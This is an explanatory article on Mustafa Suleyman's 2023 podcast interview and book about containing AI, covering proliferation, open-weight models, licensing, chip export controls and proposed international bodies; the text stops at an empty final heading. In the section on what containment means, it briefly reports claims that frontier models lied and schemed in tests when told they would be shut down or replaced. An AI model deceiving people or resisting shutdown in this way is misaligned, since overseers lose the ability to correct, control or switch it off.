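# Mustafa Suleyman on containing AI: the 2023 Your Undivided Attention interview

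## The episode, its guest and the meaning of containment

*Mustafa Suleyman Says We Need to Contain AI* is episode 76 of the Center for Humane Technology's *Your Undivided Attention*, a podcast about how new technologies change people's lives. The Center, an American non-profit, released the 32-minute episode on 28 September 2023. The guest, Mustafa Suleyman, is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the artificial intelligence (AI) laboratory DeepMind and was then running a newer company, Inflection AI. Earlier that month he had published *The Coming Wave*, a book written with Michael Bhaskar about AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living organisms. The central idea of both the book and the episode is that society needs the ability to limit a technology, control it and, if necessary, shut it down. Suleyman calls this ability containment.

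Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, two of the founders of the Center for Humane Technology, host the podcast. This account relies on the show's published description, which doesn't name the interviewer. According to that description, Suleyman expects "the most productive decade in the history of our species", but he thinks people will get the full benefits of AI only if they learn to contain it, which includes "collectively saying no to certain forms of progress". He also thinks everyone can take part, both by hands-on work shaping the technology and by pushing for suitable governance. In a shorter blurb, the Center adds that he wants regulation "before it's too late" and that people will have to get good at refusing progress "for the first time".

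The Center calls the link between benefit and refusal a paradox, though it is a fairly mild one, because Suleyman sees the refusals as a condition of enjoying the productive decade. They are selective. In the book he doubts that governments or companies would accept general moratoriums, and he considers a ban on new technology dangerous in itself because stagnant societies tend to collapse. The refusals also have to be collective, since a company that turns down a risky project on its own may leave it to a competitor.

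The phrase "for the first time" is harder to defend. In the TED talk *The Narrow Path*, Harris (2025) listed several occasions on which countries had already said no: the nuclear test ban treaty, the restraint that even the United States and China showed over editing the human germ line, and the Montreal Protocol, which protected the ozone layer. He conceded that AI is much harder than any of these. The new step would therefore be to refuse parts of a technology that nearly every industry and every army wants.

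### Suleyman and his book

Suleyman was born in London in 1984, the son of a taxi driver and a nurse. He dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service for young Muslims and later worked on human rights for London's city government, according to UC Santa Barbara's *Everyone will have their own AI soon*, a notice for one of his book talks. In the summer of 2010 he founded DeepMind with Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, in an office overlooking Russell Square. They wanted to build software that could imitate and eventually outperform every human cognitive ability. Google bought the company in 2014 for $650 million. The podcast's description calls Suleyman "founder of Google's DeepMind", but he was one of three founders, and the company was independent for its first four years. After a decade at DeepMind he became Google's vice president for AI product management and AI policy.

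In 2022 he started Inflection AI with Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, and the researcher Karén Simonyan. Its product was Pi, short for "personal intelligence", a chatbot promoted as a kind and supportive companion. Inflection is a public benefit corporation, so its charter commits it to a public purpose as well as to profit. He cited that legal form in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), an interview from the week of the book's launch, as evidence that the new AI leaders were more responsible than the heads of the old social media companies. By then he had visited the White House twice since May with other AI executives to discuss safety.

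Suleyman was therefore calling for limits on an industry in which he competed. Interviewers noticed this, and 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice charity with its own podcast, discussed with him whether it was dangerous for Inflection to train models far larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best. He told Axios that AI was doing no "real harm at this stage", but that he would rather regulate too early, and lose some innovation, than too late. He has since moved to Microsoft, where he runs the AI division.

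His co-author Bhaskar is a British writer and publisher, but the book is written in the first person as Suleyman, who says he had been making its argument in private for a decade. The first chapter describes two scenes from those years. A few years after founding DeepMind, he told a boardroom of technology founders and chief executives that AI might destroy privacy, arm hackers and put large numbers of people out of work. He ended with a still from *The Simpsons* of townspeople carrying clubs and torches, and told the room that the pitchforks were coming for them. They stared blankly, then reassured him about new jobs. Years later, shortly before the COVID-19 pandemic, he attended a university seminar where a professor described benchtop machines that print DNA and cost a few tens of thousands of dollars. The professor concluded that a single person probably "has the capacity to kill a billion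 people". The audience quibbled, and then everyone, including Suleyman, went to dinner. He calls this reaction pessimism aversion, the habit of looking away from a conclusion because it is frightening.

It plausibly describes how executives behave, and it is also convenient for an author because it accounts in advance for anyone who finds the book too gloomy. Some of the founders' objections were economic arguments, and diagnosing the founders does not answer those arguments.

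Suleyman wants readers to face a dilemma. If powerful technology spreads freely, someone will eventually use it to cause a catastrophe. If states try to prevent that by watching everyone all the time, the result is a surveillance dystopia. Giving up the technology isn't a solution either, because people need it for medicine, energy and much else. Suleyman and Bhaskar call any course between catastrophe and dystopia a "narrow path". Harris later built the TED talk on the same phrase and nearly the same pair of failures, which he called chaos and dystopia.

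### The Center for Humane Technology

Harris was a design ethicist at Google before he became a technology critic. He became widely known through *The Social Dilemma*, a 2020 Netflix film about how social media companies hold people's attention, and until 2023 the Center worked mostly on that subject. Harris described the change in The Great Simplification's *Ending the AI Arms Race* (2026). In January 2023, he and Raskin had calls from people inside the AI laboratories. The callers said that a large jump in capability was coming (they meant GPT-4, still unreleased) and that the race between the companies was out of control. In a race dynamic, each competitor speeds up for fear that the others will, even if all would prefer to go slower. The callers wanted the Center to alert Washington and the public. Harris recalls asking why the people who had worked on AI safety for years were not handling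 the problem.

Harris and Raskin then interviewed about a hundred people and condensed what they heard into a talk, *The AI Dilemma*. They gave it to officials, national security staff and journalists in New York, Washington and San Francisco, and a recording went online in April 2023. Harris connected the group's earlier subject to AI by arguing that a social media feed is already a "baby AI". It only chooses which posts people see, but in his view that was enough to damage democracies and young people's mental health. The argument offers only an analogy as evidence about more capable systems, but it explains why a group with a record on social media thought itself competent to speak about AI.

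In September, Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, opened the AI Insight Forums, a series of closed-door meetings on AI, and invited Harris and Raskin to speak at the first. The podcast covered the meeting in a short episode just before the one with Suleyman. He was talking to people who already agreed with much of his case, and Harris called his book "a brave wake-up call" in an endorsement printed in the paperback.

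### The systems in question

A present-day AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. Developers set the weights through training, in which they run enormous amounts of text or other data through the model and adjust the weights a little each time to improve its predictions. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time, so it can be an ordinary one two years later.

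Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. For the usual kind of language model a rule of thumb gives it as

$$C \approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how to adjust the weights. A model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data thus needs about $6 \times 10^{23}$ operations. Ten times the parameters and ten times the data would make that a hundred times as much. This helps in reading Suleyman's remark to Axios that companies would welcome government in once their models were 100 times larger than the frontier models of 2023. He did not specify whether he meant parameters or compute, and the two can differ by a wide margin.

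Most leading companies keep their models' weights on their own servers and let customers use the models remotely. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run the model, and the maker cannot recall them. Suleyman calls such models "open source", a term that strictly also implies publishing the code and often the data. He told 80,000 Hours that open-sourcing every new generation of frontier models would probably cause "a rapid proliferation of power", meaning that small groups, or even individuals, would gain abilities that only states have had. He uses "proliferation" for the spread of a technology to more people as it becomes cheaper and easier to use. He added that he had taken "a lot of heat" for this view, which concerned future models rather than those of 2023.

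### What containment means

The glossary of *The Coming Wave* defines containment as "the ability to monitor, curtail, control, and potentially even close down technologies". In the first chapter, Suleyman describes it as an interlocking set of technical, social and legal mechanisms that work at every possible level, which are the means for a society to exercise that ability. Both descriptions refer to whole technologies rather than individual products or machines.

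The four verbs in the glossary describe measures of very different strength. Monitoring a technology may require only inspectors and a duty to report, while closing one down means that nobody anywhere continues to use it. Suleyman said, in a remark quoted in the UC Santa Barbara notice, that the current model for containment was red teaming, in which testers attack a new AI model to find its failures and harmful uses. This is at the weak end of the scale, because red teaming can show a company that its model is dangerous but doesn't stop another company from building the same thing. Aviation, his favourite success, is somewhere in the middle. He called modern aircraft "unbelievably safe" and credited an extremely strict licensing regime, under which builders and operators need official permission. Since aircraft are everywhere, a technology can evidently spread across the world and still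 count as contained, provided that someone controls how people build and use it.

This affects how to read the two chapter titles that frame the book, "Containment Is Not Possible" and "Containment Must Be Possible". They contradict each other only if "containment" means equally strict control in both. Stopping AI altogether may well be impossible even if something like the regime for aircraft is possible. In any case, the second title expresses a need. The consequences of failure would be terrible, which is a reason to look hard for a method but not evidence that one exists. Suleyman acknowledges this, writing that containment appears impossible from where he stands and that he would like nothing more than to be wrong.

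Containment is different from alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the aims its makers or users intend. The DNA printer from the seminar has no aims to align, but it still matters a great deal who can buy one and whether anyone checks what they print. A perfectly aligned AI model raises the same problem if its user intends harm. For very capable AI, though, the power to shut a system down may depend on alignment having at least partly worked. A society can switch off a misbehaving system only if the system does not prevent it, and Harris, in the TED talk, pointed to frontier models that lied and schemed in tests when told that they would be shut down or replaced.

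Containment was also the American Cold War policy of limiting the Soviet Union's expansion. Suleyman told Axios that he did not regard technology as that kind of adversary, but he borrowed the idea of a master plan that a country follows for decades. The American policy was directed at a rival state, whereas Suleyman also wanted governments to restrain their own companies, and he suggested applying the thinking behind export controls on China to domestic developers.

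In a narrower technical sense, containment means keeping one AI system inside a sealed computer, with no network connection and few ways to influence the people around it. That could be one of Suleyman's technical mechanisms, but his containment also has to work on systems that millions of people already use. He told Axios that people could stay in control because AI runs on physical chips and cables, and because the internet is "quite a well-policed environment" even for an open-source model. The point about chips is stronger, because someone who has downloaded an open-weight model can run it privately without an internet connection, beyond the reach of network policing. In a survey of 213 AI experts for Axios, only 19 per cent were confident that humans would stay in control.

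Hollywood's striking screenwriters settled with the studios in the week the episode was released. *Mustapha Suleyman says we must "contain" future AI development* (2023), a blog post from the following days, presented their contract as containment already achieved. According to the terms it quotes from *Wired*, studios may not use AI to write or rewrite scripts, must disclose any AI-generated material they give writers, and need the writers' permission before training AI on their scripts. Writers may still use AI themselves. The contract is a good example of the collective refusal Suleyman had in mind, and of ordinary people taking part in it. In the glossary's terms, it curtails one use in one industry and leaves the models as capable as before. The writers could enforce their terms because the studios needed scripts and had gone without new ones for nearly five months. Anyone who wanted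 similar leverage over a company training a frontier model would have to control something that company cannot do without, such as its chips or its legal permission to operate.

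## Why Suleyman expects AI to spread

Suleyman bases his forecast for AI on the history of technology. In the first chapter of *The Coming Wave*, he and Bhaskar describe a "seemingly immutable law" that almost every foundational technology, from pottery to planes, gets cheaper and easier to use and then spreads. He explained why this happens in 2023 on *Making Sense*, the writer Sam Harris's podcast. People who find a tool useful experiment with it and adapt it, which makes it cheaper and better and so attracts more people. He added that inventors can't keep an idea to themselves for long, because many others will have roughly the same idea within weeks, months or years. He gave artificial light as an example of how far costs can fall. The labour that bought 50 minutes of light in the eighteenth century now buys 50 years, about half a million times as much.

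Once many people have a tool, its maker no longer decides what they do with it. The book's third chapter, which the publisher reprinted as *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave* (2025), gives many examples. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph for recording thoughts and helping the blind, and was horrified that most people wanted to play music. Refrigerator makers didn't intend to damage the ozone layer with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). Doctors who overuse antibiotics make them less effective, which Suleyman calls a "revenge effect" because the harm contradicts the original purpose. Several of the unplanned effects he lists were harmless or welcome, so unpredictability alone doesn't make a case for containment. The case also depends on his claim, in the same chapter, that the harms grow with a technology's power.

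The law is weaker than it looks. The book counts 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, meaning ones that make many others possible, as electricity did. All of them spread, but a technology that had stayed rare would never have made the list. On Making Sense, Suleyman came close to building spread into the definition when he limited the claim to technologies that had been useful and general. In *AI’s Wave*, a review of the book, Mitcham and Fuchs add that professional historians would call its picture of successive waves simplistic. Suleyman doesn't need a law to expect AI to spread, since AI is plainly useful and its cost is plainly falling. But nobody can tell from the history how fast AI will spread, or whether governments can regulate it as it spreads, as they did with aircraft.

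### Four features and five incentives

Suleyman thinks AI and synthetic biology will be harder to contain than earlier technologies because they share four features: asymmetry, hyper-evolution, omni-use and autonomy.

Asymmetry means that a small group can do damage out of proportion to its size and budget. According to the study guide SuperSummary, the book's example is a group of Ukrainian software engineers, drone hobbyists and soldiers who attacked Russian vehicles and a supply base in 2022 with small explosives on cheap drones. Hyper-evolution is very fast improvement through repeated trial and revision. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, an excerpt published the week the book came out, Suleyman (2023) linked it to the move from "atoms" to "bits", since engineers can revise software far more quickly than physical machines. He also credits falling costs, which in his account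 drive innovation at least as much as scientific breakthroughs do, according to a review from NDU Press (2025).

Omni-use means one technology serves a huge range of purposes. Unlike a nuclear weapon, which has one purpose, a model that helps a chemist find a drug may also help someone find a poison, so a government that bans the model loses the drug as well. Autonomy is the ability to act without a person directing each step. The less human intervention a technology needs, the more likely people are to lose control of it.

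These features support different conclusions. Hyper-evolution and omni-use are reasons to expect control to fail. Asymmetry is mainly a reason to fear that failure, because it raises the damage each new owner can do, though it could favour defenders in some fields. Autonomy adds a danger that would exist even if only one careful company had the technology.

The book's opening chapter names three incentives: competition between states, financial reward and an open, international research culture in which scientists gain standing by publishing. The later chapter "Unstoppable Incentives" adds ego and the need to solve global problems, such as climate change and ageing populations. These incentives are harder to overcome because they act on different people. A tax might reduce the profit from a risky model, but it wouldn't reassure a general who fears a rival army or satisfy a researcher who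 wants to be first. Governments also want both to restrain the technology and to own the best of it, and in the 2023 excerpt Suleyman concludes that "advantage and control point in opposing directions".

### The race between companies

The hosts of *Your Undivided Attention* give a narrower explanation, about a handful of companies. In the Center for Humane Technology's *Ask Us Anything 2025* (2025), a listener asked why AI companies kept releasing products despite terrible and preventable harms, and whether profit was the only reason. Tristan Harris answered that many of the companies aren't even profitable. He described a cycle in which a company launches an impressive model, attracts millions of users and shows the numbers to investors. The company uses the investors' money to hire researchers and build data centres, then combines these with data from its users to train the next model.

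AI companies are competing for dominance over intellectual work in general, and each believes that if it loses, it will be under the winner's power for good. Aza Raskin argued that if profit were the only motive, one would expect lawsuits over copyright and teenagers' suicides to slow the companies down, but they don't because the prize makes such costs irrelevant. As a hypothetical example, suppose a company believes that moving faster raises its chance of winning a trillion-dollar market by one percentage point. That increase is worth $10 billion to the company, so $5 billion in damages would not change its plans.

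Harris and Raskin infer these motives largely from how the companies behave, and a theory in which no harm is big enough to matter is hard to refute. Harris himself said that Google had considered Character.AI's companion chatbots too risky to offer itself, which complicates the theory because at least one large company did hold back. But a separate company offered them anyway, which fits the theory's other claim, that one firm's caution changes little. Suleyman's five incentives and the hosts' race dynamic therefore lead to similar advice, which is that fines and lawsuits will do little if they leave the prize in place, and that a limit has to bind all the competitors at once.

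### The dispute over open-weight models

Proliferation is easiest to see with open-weight models, since everyone with suitable hardware can get a released model on the same day. *What do we know about Mustafa Suleyman’s position on AI*, a collection of his statements, quotes a 2023 Twitter post in which he wrote that "naive open source" would, if left unchecked, "almost certainly cause catastrophe" in 20 years' time. In Marketplace's *It’s imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he said that only 20 organisations could then train really powerful models, and asked what would happen if 200 million people could within a decade. OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, had already gone further, and Fortune (2023) quoted him as saying that the company had been "flat out" wrong to share its work openly and that within a few years everyone would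 see why.

Both men worked for companies that sold access to closed models, and critics of such warnings pointed to this commercial interest. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic of spreading fear to capture their regulators, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He did not name Suleyman, but the objection applies to him too. The catastrophe LeCun feared was a few companies controlling AI, and he thought openness was the best protection against it. Another critic thought restricting open models was as futile as trying to stop rain by catching it in your hands.

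Suleyman conceded to 80,000 Hours that the comparison with rain was "absolutely spot on" and that his position involved "a bit of a total conflict of interest", and he hoped that people without one would make the argument too. He thought it good that Meta had released Llama 2, the leading open-weight model of that summer, because it added no material risk of catastrophe. His warning applied to models 100 to 10,000 times larger. He also expected, though he wasn't certain, that developers could remove dangerous knowledge before release and that others would find it hard to put back. So he and the defenders of open models disagreed mostly about when the danger would begin and whether anyone could do something about it.

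On Making Sense in 2023, Suleyman predicted that open-source developers would match GPT-4 and Inflection's own best models within two to three years, and they did. In June 2026, Sebastian Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, estimated in the Council's *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* that China's laboratories, which produce the best open-weight models, were only eight months behind the American ones. He was worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model so good at cyberattacks that the American government had intervened to restrict it. He expected a Chinese laboratory to reach the same level and, if it kept to current practice, publish the weights. His estimates of the lag, which range from eight to fifteen months, would put this between December 2026 and the middle of 2027.

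He gave the example of a large cyberattack in Mexico in which hackers used Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. The two companies cut off the hackers' access, and the attack ended. Nobody could have done that if the models had been published and the hackers had run them on their own computers.

Western companies have kept releasing open weights as well. The French company Mistral publishes the weights of many of its models, and in August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss, little more than two years after Sutskever had called such releases unwise. A month earlier, the American government had encouraged open models in its AI Action Plan, partly because it hoped American ones would become the world's standard. National rivalry, the first of Suleyman's incentives, was therefore a reason to release models openly.

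Suleyman has since argued that cheap models are further behind than they seem. He told Semafor in May 2026 that distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, often leads to a dead end because the developer has merely "stuffed" the model with someone else's knowledge. He was building competing models at Microsoft, so he still had the conflict of interest he admitted in 2023. He may still be right that the usual estimates of the lag are too short. But the lag is the wrong measure of the danger he described in 2023, because a model that can help someone attack a power grid is still dangerous when a better one exists.

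### How quickly a fixed ability gets cheaper

Researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less training compute. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the improvement at about sixfold a year. If an ability needs $C_0$ operations today, then after $t$ years it needs

$$C(t) = \frac{C_0}{6^{t}}.$$

An ability that takes $10^{26}$ operations now would take about $1.7 \times 10^{25}$ after one year, $2.8 \times 10^{24}$ after two and $4.6 \times 10^{23}$ after three. The last figure is a little less than the compute calculated earlier for the 70-billion-parameter model. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further.

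The calculation assumes that the rate holds for three years and applies to the ability in question. At a threefold yearly improvement, the third-year figure would be eight times as high, at $3.7 \times 10^{24}$. The calculation also assumes that other developers learn the new methods, which the leading laboratories no longer routinely publish. The leaders benefit from the same methods, so followers may never catch up with them, but followers only have to reach the level at which a model becomes dangerous.

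Suleyman had seen the same trend by 2023. On Making Sense he compared GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters in 2020, with models of about 2 billion that did broadly the same work three years later. A smaller model is much cheaper to run, though it saves less in training if it learns from more data. Such gains make containment harder, because a better training method can reach another laboratory through a paper or an employee who changes jobs, without the manufacturing that chips require.

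### "Containment must be possible"

Suleyman still concludes that "for all our sakes" containment must be possible. Needing containment doesn't prove it is feasible, so the sentence makes sense only as advice to try even if the odds are poor. Those odds matter a good deal, because by his own account a determined attempt could produce a surveillance state. The best evidence about them is the record of earlier attempts.

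In the 2023 excerpt, Suleyman lists questions for judging whether a technology can be contained and illustrates several with historical cases. AI looks hard to contain on most of these questions.

| Case | What made it easier to contain | The same test for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | They have a single purpose | AI has countless purposes |
| CFCs | Cheaper and safer substitutes existed | No substitute offers the same benefits |
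| Fighter jets | Their price did not collapse as that of transistors did | The compute for a given ability falls every year |
| Chemical weapons | They bring little strategic advantage | States expect a very large advantage |

Supply is the exception, because making chips takes rare machines and expertise, which he thinks helps containment in the near term. The CFC case also offers some hope, because governments phased the chemicals out after factories all over the world had adopted them. But AI may be harder to phase out, because copies of a model's weights don't wear out as old refrigerators do.

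Nuclear weapons are the strongest case against his law, because they are enormously valuable militarily, yet very few states have held them in eight decades. In the 1960s people feared that two dozen states would have them, but The Japan Times' *The dream of nuclear disarmament* (2004) listed only eight, and North Korea has since become the ninth. According to the history site Bunk, after India's test in 1974 the United States renewed its security guarantees to allies that went without the bomb, and the Soviet Union restrained its own allies. South Africa built six warheads and dismantled them. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their soil in return for economic and security assistance.

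The book counts nuclear weapons among the most contained technologies in history but does not consider the problem solved. It attributes their containment to their cost and difficulty, their obvious deadliness, long international effort and a good deal of luck. Luck better explains why nobody has used one since 1945 than why so few states own them. The difficulty of making the nuclear material and the bargains between states explain the small number of owners more convincingly, and of these two causes, only the bargains apply easily to AI.

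Mallaby wants to copy them. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let states without the bomb have civilian nuclear technology if they accepted inspections. He proposed in the Council on Foreign Relations interview that a country with a responsible AI safety institute should get its own switch to turn models off. He thinks inspection is practical because developers train frontier models on huge, visible clusters of chips. That is true of today's frontier models, but at a sixfold yearly improvement, a cluster less than a two-hundredth of the size could train an equally capable model in the same time three years later, and the inspectors would have to find that cluster too.

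## What he asked of governments

If inspectors have to find ever smaller clusters of chips, they will need ever wider powers to search, and a government with enough of those powers can watch everyone. This is one side of the dilemma at the centre of *The Coming Wave*, in which weak control of technology risks catastrophes such as engineered pandemics, total control risks a surveillance state, and refusing the technology risks stagnation. Suleyman and Bhaskar think the narrow path between these dangers gets harder to follow as the technology gets cheaper. Even a society that has avoided these dangers for a decade must keep avoiding them.

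Suleyman concedes that each catastrophe may be unlikely. Unlikely events still matter if the chance recurs every year. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the yearly chance is $p$ and the years are independent. The chance of at least one catastrophe in $n$ years is

$$P = 1 - (1-p)^n.$$

A risk of 1 per cent a year comes to about 40 per cent over 50 years, and a risk of 0.1 per cent a year comes to about 5 per cent, so a measure that only lowers the risk can be well worth having. But the formula also applies to the opposite danger. If a government holds sweeping powers for 50 years, the risk that someone will abuse them also accumulates over that time.

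He told 80,000 Hours that centralised power was an "equally bad" threat, and that he wanted a "shackled Leviathan", meaning a state strong enough to keep order but under firm limits. The book's three dangers make the choice look starker than it is, because inspecting a few dozen data centres is far less intrusive than reading everybody's messages. The amount of surveillance needed for containment depends mostly on how small a dangerous project can become.

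### The ten measures

The book's last full chapter is a programme of ten measures, which Suleyman pictures as circles widening from the few people who build AI to the whole public:

1. Technical safety: a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, and a reliable off switch.
2. Audits: outside checks on what models can do.
3. Choke points: control of scarce supplies, to slow development and buy time.
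4. Makers: developers who build in controls from the start, with critics working among them.
5. Businesses: companies whose legal form balances profit with safety.
6. Governments: states that build, license and monitor technology.
7. Alliances: treaties and shared international bodies.
8. Culture: a habit of admitting failures quickly so that others can learn from them.
9. Movements: public pressure on everyone else in the list.
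10. Coherence: making the other nine reinforce one another.

Reviewers disagreed about the list. Diplomatic Courier's *Keeping AIs in Their Box* called the steps "generally sensible", while Mitcham and Fuchs thought the policy proposals were the most problematic part of a book that is three-quarters argument that containment is not possible. Both judgements are fair. Few people would object to better audits or more candour about failures, but measures strong enough to stop a determined company or country need state power, and Suleyman's own account of incentives makes those measures doubtful.

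### Licensing

Under a licensing system, a national regulator would decide whether a developer may build or release a powerful model. Suleyman's example is aviation, where the regulator approves each design, checks that each aircraft is fit to fly, and can ground every aircraft of a type after a crash. A similar system for AI could require developers to get one permission to train a model and another to release it, with stricter conditions for more capable models.

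He told 80,000 Hours that companies should have two legal duties, which such a regulator could check. They would submit to "scale audits", which establish how large their latest models are. They would also have to meet a standard on harmful capabilities, so that a model could not make it easier for people without specialist knowledge to build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. In *The AI power paradox*, an essay written with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, Suleyman (2023) added that a system's developer and owner should have to prove it safe. Licensing would slow the spread by keeping a model that failed its tests off the market. It would do less to prevent theft or leaks. According to the same essay, Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the internet within days of its debut.

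Suleyman and Bremmer identified a further weakness in the comparison with aviation. They wrote that AI systems are unlike aeroplanes, whose makers improve them gradually and whose worst failures are individual accidents. Aviation regulators have learned a great deal from crashes, and they can ground the surviving aircraft while they learn, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model from use in the same way. Aviation does show that people will accept strict permission requirements for a technology they depend on.

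Yann LeCun's complaint about regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, applies most strongly to licences because they have fixed costs. If the tests and lawyers cost $5 million, that is 0.5 per cent of a billion-dollar training budget but half of a $10 million one. Suleyman and Bremmer replied that governments must guard against capture, keep a final veto, and involve scientists, trade unions and civil society groups alongside the companies. They added that special rules for the largest companies need not stifle start-ups. But they wanted those companies to help write the rules from the start, which is how capture often begins. Exempting smaller projects would answer the complaint better, although falling training costs will bring dangerous models below any fixed compute threshold.

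American law presents another difficulty because it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) argued in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that, either way, any system for licensing them should include free-speech protections.

### Chips

Controlling a chokepoint, a stage of the supply chain run by very few firms, slows everyone who depends on it. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC needs. A handful of cloud companies rent out much of the computing power.

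Suleyman wanted Washington to use sales of Nvidia's chips to set global rules for AI. *U.S. should use Nvidia's powerful chips as a 'chokepoint'* (Gordon, 2023) reports that he told the *Financial Times* every buyer should have to sign at least the voluntary commitments that seven companies had made at the White House that July. Those companies had promised to test models before release, invest in cybersecurity and develop ways to reveal AI-generated content. The proposal would steer AI development more than slow it, since buyers who signed would still get the chips. He put the odds of American legislation at "very low", so a condition on chip sales may have looked like a way around Congress. The government would still need legal authority to impose one on domestic buyers. The condition would have changed little for Inflection, which had already signed the commitments and had Nvidia as an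 investor.

In 2022 the United States imposed export controls that barred sales of the most advanced chips to China, which Suleyman described to 80,000 Hours as "a declaration of economic war". Nvidia then sold China a weaker chip, the H800. He thought it slowed Chinese developers by 30 to 50 per cent, and that they could make up the difference by buying 50 per cent more chips. That would be enough for a 30 per cent slowdown, which requires about 43 per cent more chips, but a 50 per cent slowdown requires twice as many. He expected the ban on the next generation of chips to be a "really significant block".

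The policy has not been applied consistently enough to test it properly. President Trump reversed the Biden administration's effort to keep high-end chips from China, a decision that Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, attacked in The Verge's *Jake Sullivan is furious that Trump destroyed his AI foreign policy*. Sebastian Mallaby's estimate that Chinese laboratories are about eight months behind therefore doesn't show how far behind they would be under consistent controls, or under none.

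Even perfect chip controls would do little to stop existing models from spreading because, as Suleyman and Bremmer pointed out, a trained model needs far fewer chips to run than to train. Khawam (2026) was a little more hopeful, arguing in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints. Suleyman saw controls as a way to gain time for regulators and for defensive technology, which helps only if that time is used.

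### Election campaigns

The ban on AI in elections is the clearest example of a collective refusal among his proposals. He told 80,000 Hours that people should not be able to ask Pi, his company's chatbot, how it would vote, or even how two candidates differ. He accepted that this would withhold useful information, saying "You have to take benefits away in order to avoid harms", and agreed that some benefits could come back once people understood how to provide them safely.

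Critics called him naive, because anyone could already campaign with open models such as Llama 2 and the image generator Stable Diffusion. He answered that he wasn't trying to stop every threat to democracy. He said electioneering would become a little harder, and perhaps "a little bit more taboo", if Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other large providers prohibited it in their terms of service.

That is a modest ban, which the companies would enforce on their own customers, perhaps with the state's backing. It would affect one use of AI but not the spread of models. The boundary is also hard to draw, because a question about two candidates' tax plans is about both tax and an election. In the United States, a law that stopped a chatbot from answering such a question would restrict political speech, which the courts protect strongly.

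### Expertise and international bodies

Licensing depends on officials who can assess the applications. The book proposes that governments hire technical staff, build technology themselves and keep a public record of the harms it causes. It also proposes taxes on capital and automation to pay for retraining and welfare. Suleyman and Bremmer quoted Senator Ted Cruz, who said Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing", and wanted regulators to have direct access to important models.

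For agreements between states, the book proposes a treaty comparable to the nuclear ones, along with an AI Audit Authority. The essay with Bremmer, published a few weeks earlier, is more sceptical of that comparison because private companies control AI and models are far easier to copy than bombs. It proposes three separate arrangements:

| Proposed arrangement | Model | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
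| A scientific body | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | Give governments an agreed account of AI's abilities and risks |
| An American-Chinese arrangement | Arms control | Have a third party verify limits on advanced chips and data centres |
| A Geotechnology Stability Board | The Financial Stability Board, which watches for threats to the world's banks | Coordinate the response to AI crises and have dangerous open models taken down |

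The board would have the most intrusive powers. Suleyman and Bremmer accepted that "some level of online censorship will be necessary", and suggested that Washington and Beijing might also use "interventionist cybertools" against proliferation. The board could force a website to delete a model, but deleting the copies on private computers would require powers close to those of the surveillance state in the dilemma.

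The scientific body is much less threatening. Shortly before Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, Suleyman and the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt proposed an International Panel on AI Safety in their essay *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023). Like the IPCC, it would gather existing evidence without doing its own research or recommending policies. Its experts would establish which models exist, what they can do and where they might be in three years. Eight days later, Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues (2023) published a fuller version, *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)*. Its seven authors included Bremmer, Schmidt and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

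Such a panel could not slow anything by itself, but it could tell regulators where to look. Unlike climate scientists, who publish most of their evidence, AI companies keep much of theirs secret. Suleyman and Schmidt hoped a trusted panel would create an expectation of openness. If it did not, the panel would rely on public information. They also warned against charging "head first into over-regulating" before lawmakers understood AI. That warning is in some tension with Suleyman's demand, seven weeks earlier, that the United States impose conditions on every buyer of Nvidia's chips.

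### Slow and divided states

Suleyman makes the case against relying on governments about as well as his critics do. He and Bremmer observed that the European Union took a decade or more to regulate internet platforms, and predicted that by 2026, when its AI Act was to apply in full, models would have "advanced beyond recognition". The United States and China each see AI as a contest with one winner, so a pause looks to them like unilateral disarmament. In the 2023 excerpt from the book, Suleyman also describes two Chinese policies, a regulated civilian path and a "freewheeling military-industrial one". A treaty that covered only the civilian path would miss much of what other states fear.

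On speed, he replied that the new institutions should be able to revise their rules continually, with companies taking part, while chip controls hold the technology back. He also told Axios that governments were "moving faster than they've really ever moved" in response to a new technology. On division, he and Bremmer argued that the United States and China share an interest in keeping dangerous systems away from criminals and terrorists, and could begin with safety limits in open models. This hope is reasonable because the Cold War superpowers restrained their allies over nuclear weapons, but those superpowers weren't also competing to sell the weapons to the public.

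Suleyman never thought laws would be sufficient. In a later essay, *Containment for AI* (Suleyman, 2024), he included licensing among the necessary measures but also called for mass movements and changes in company culture.

### What governments had done by December 2026

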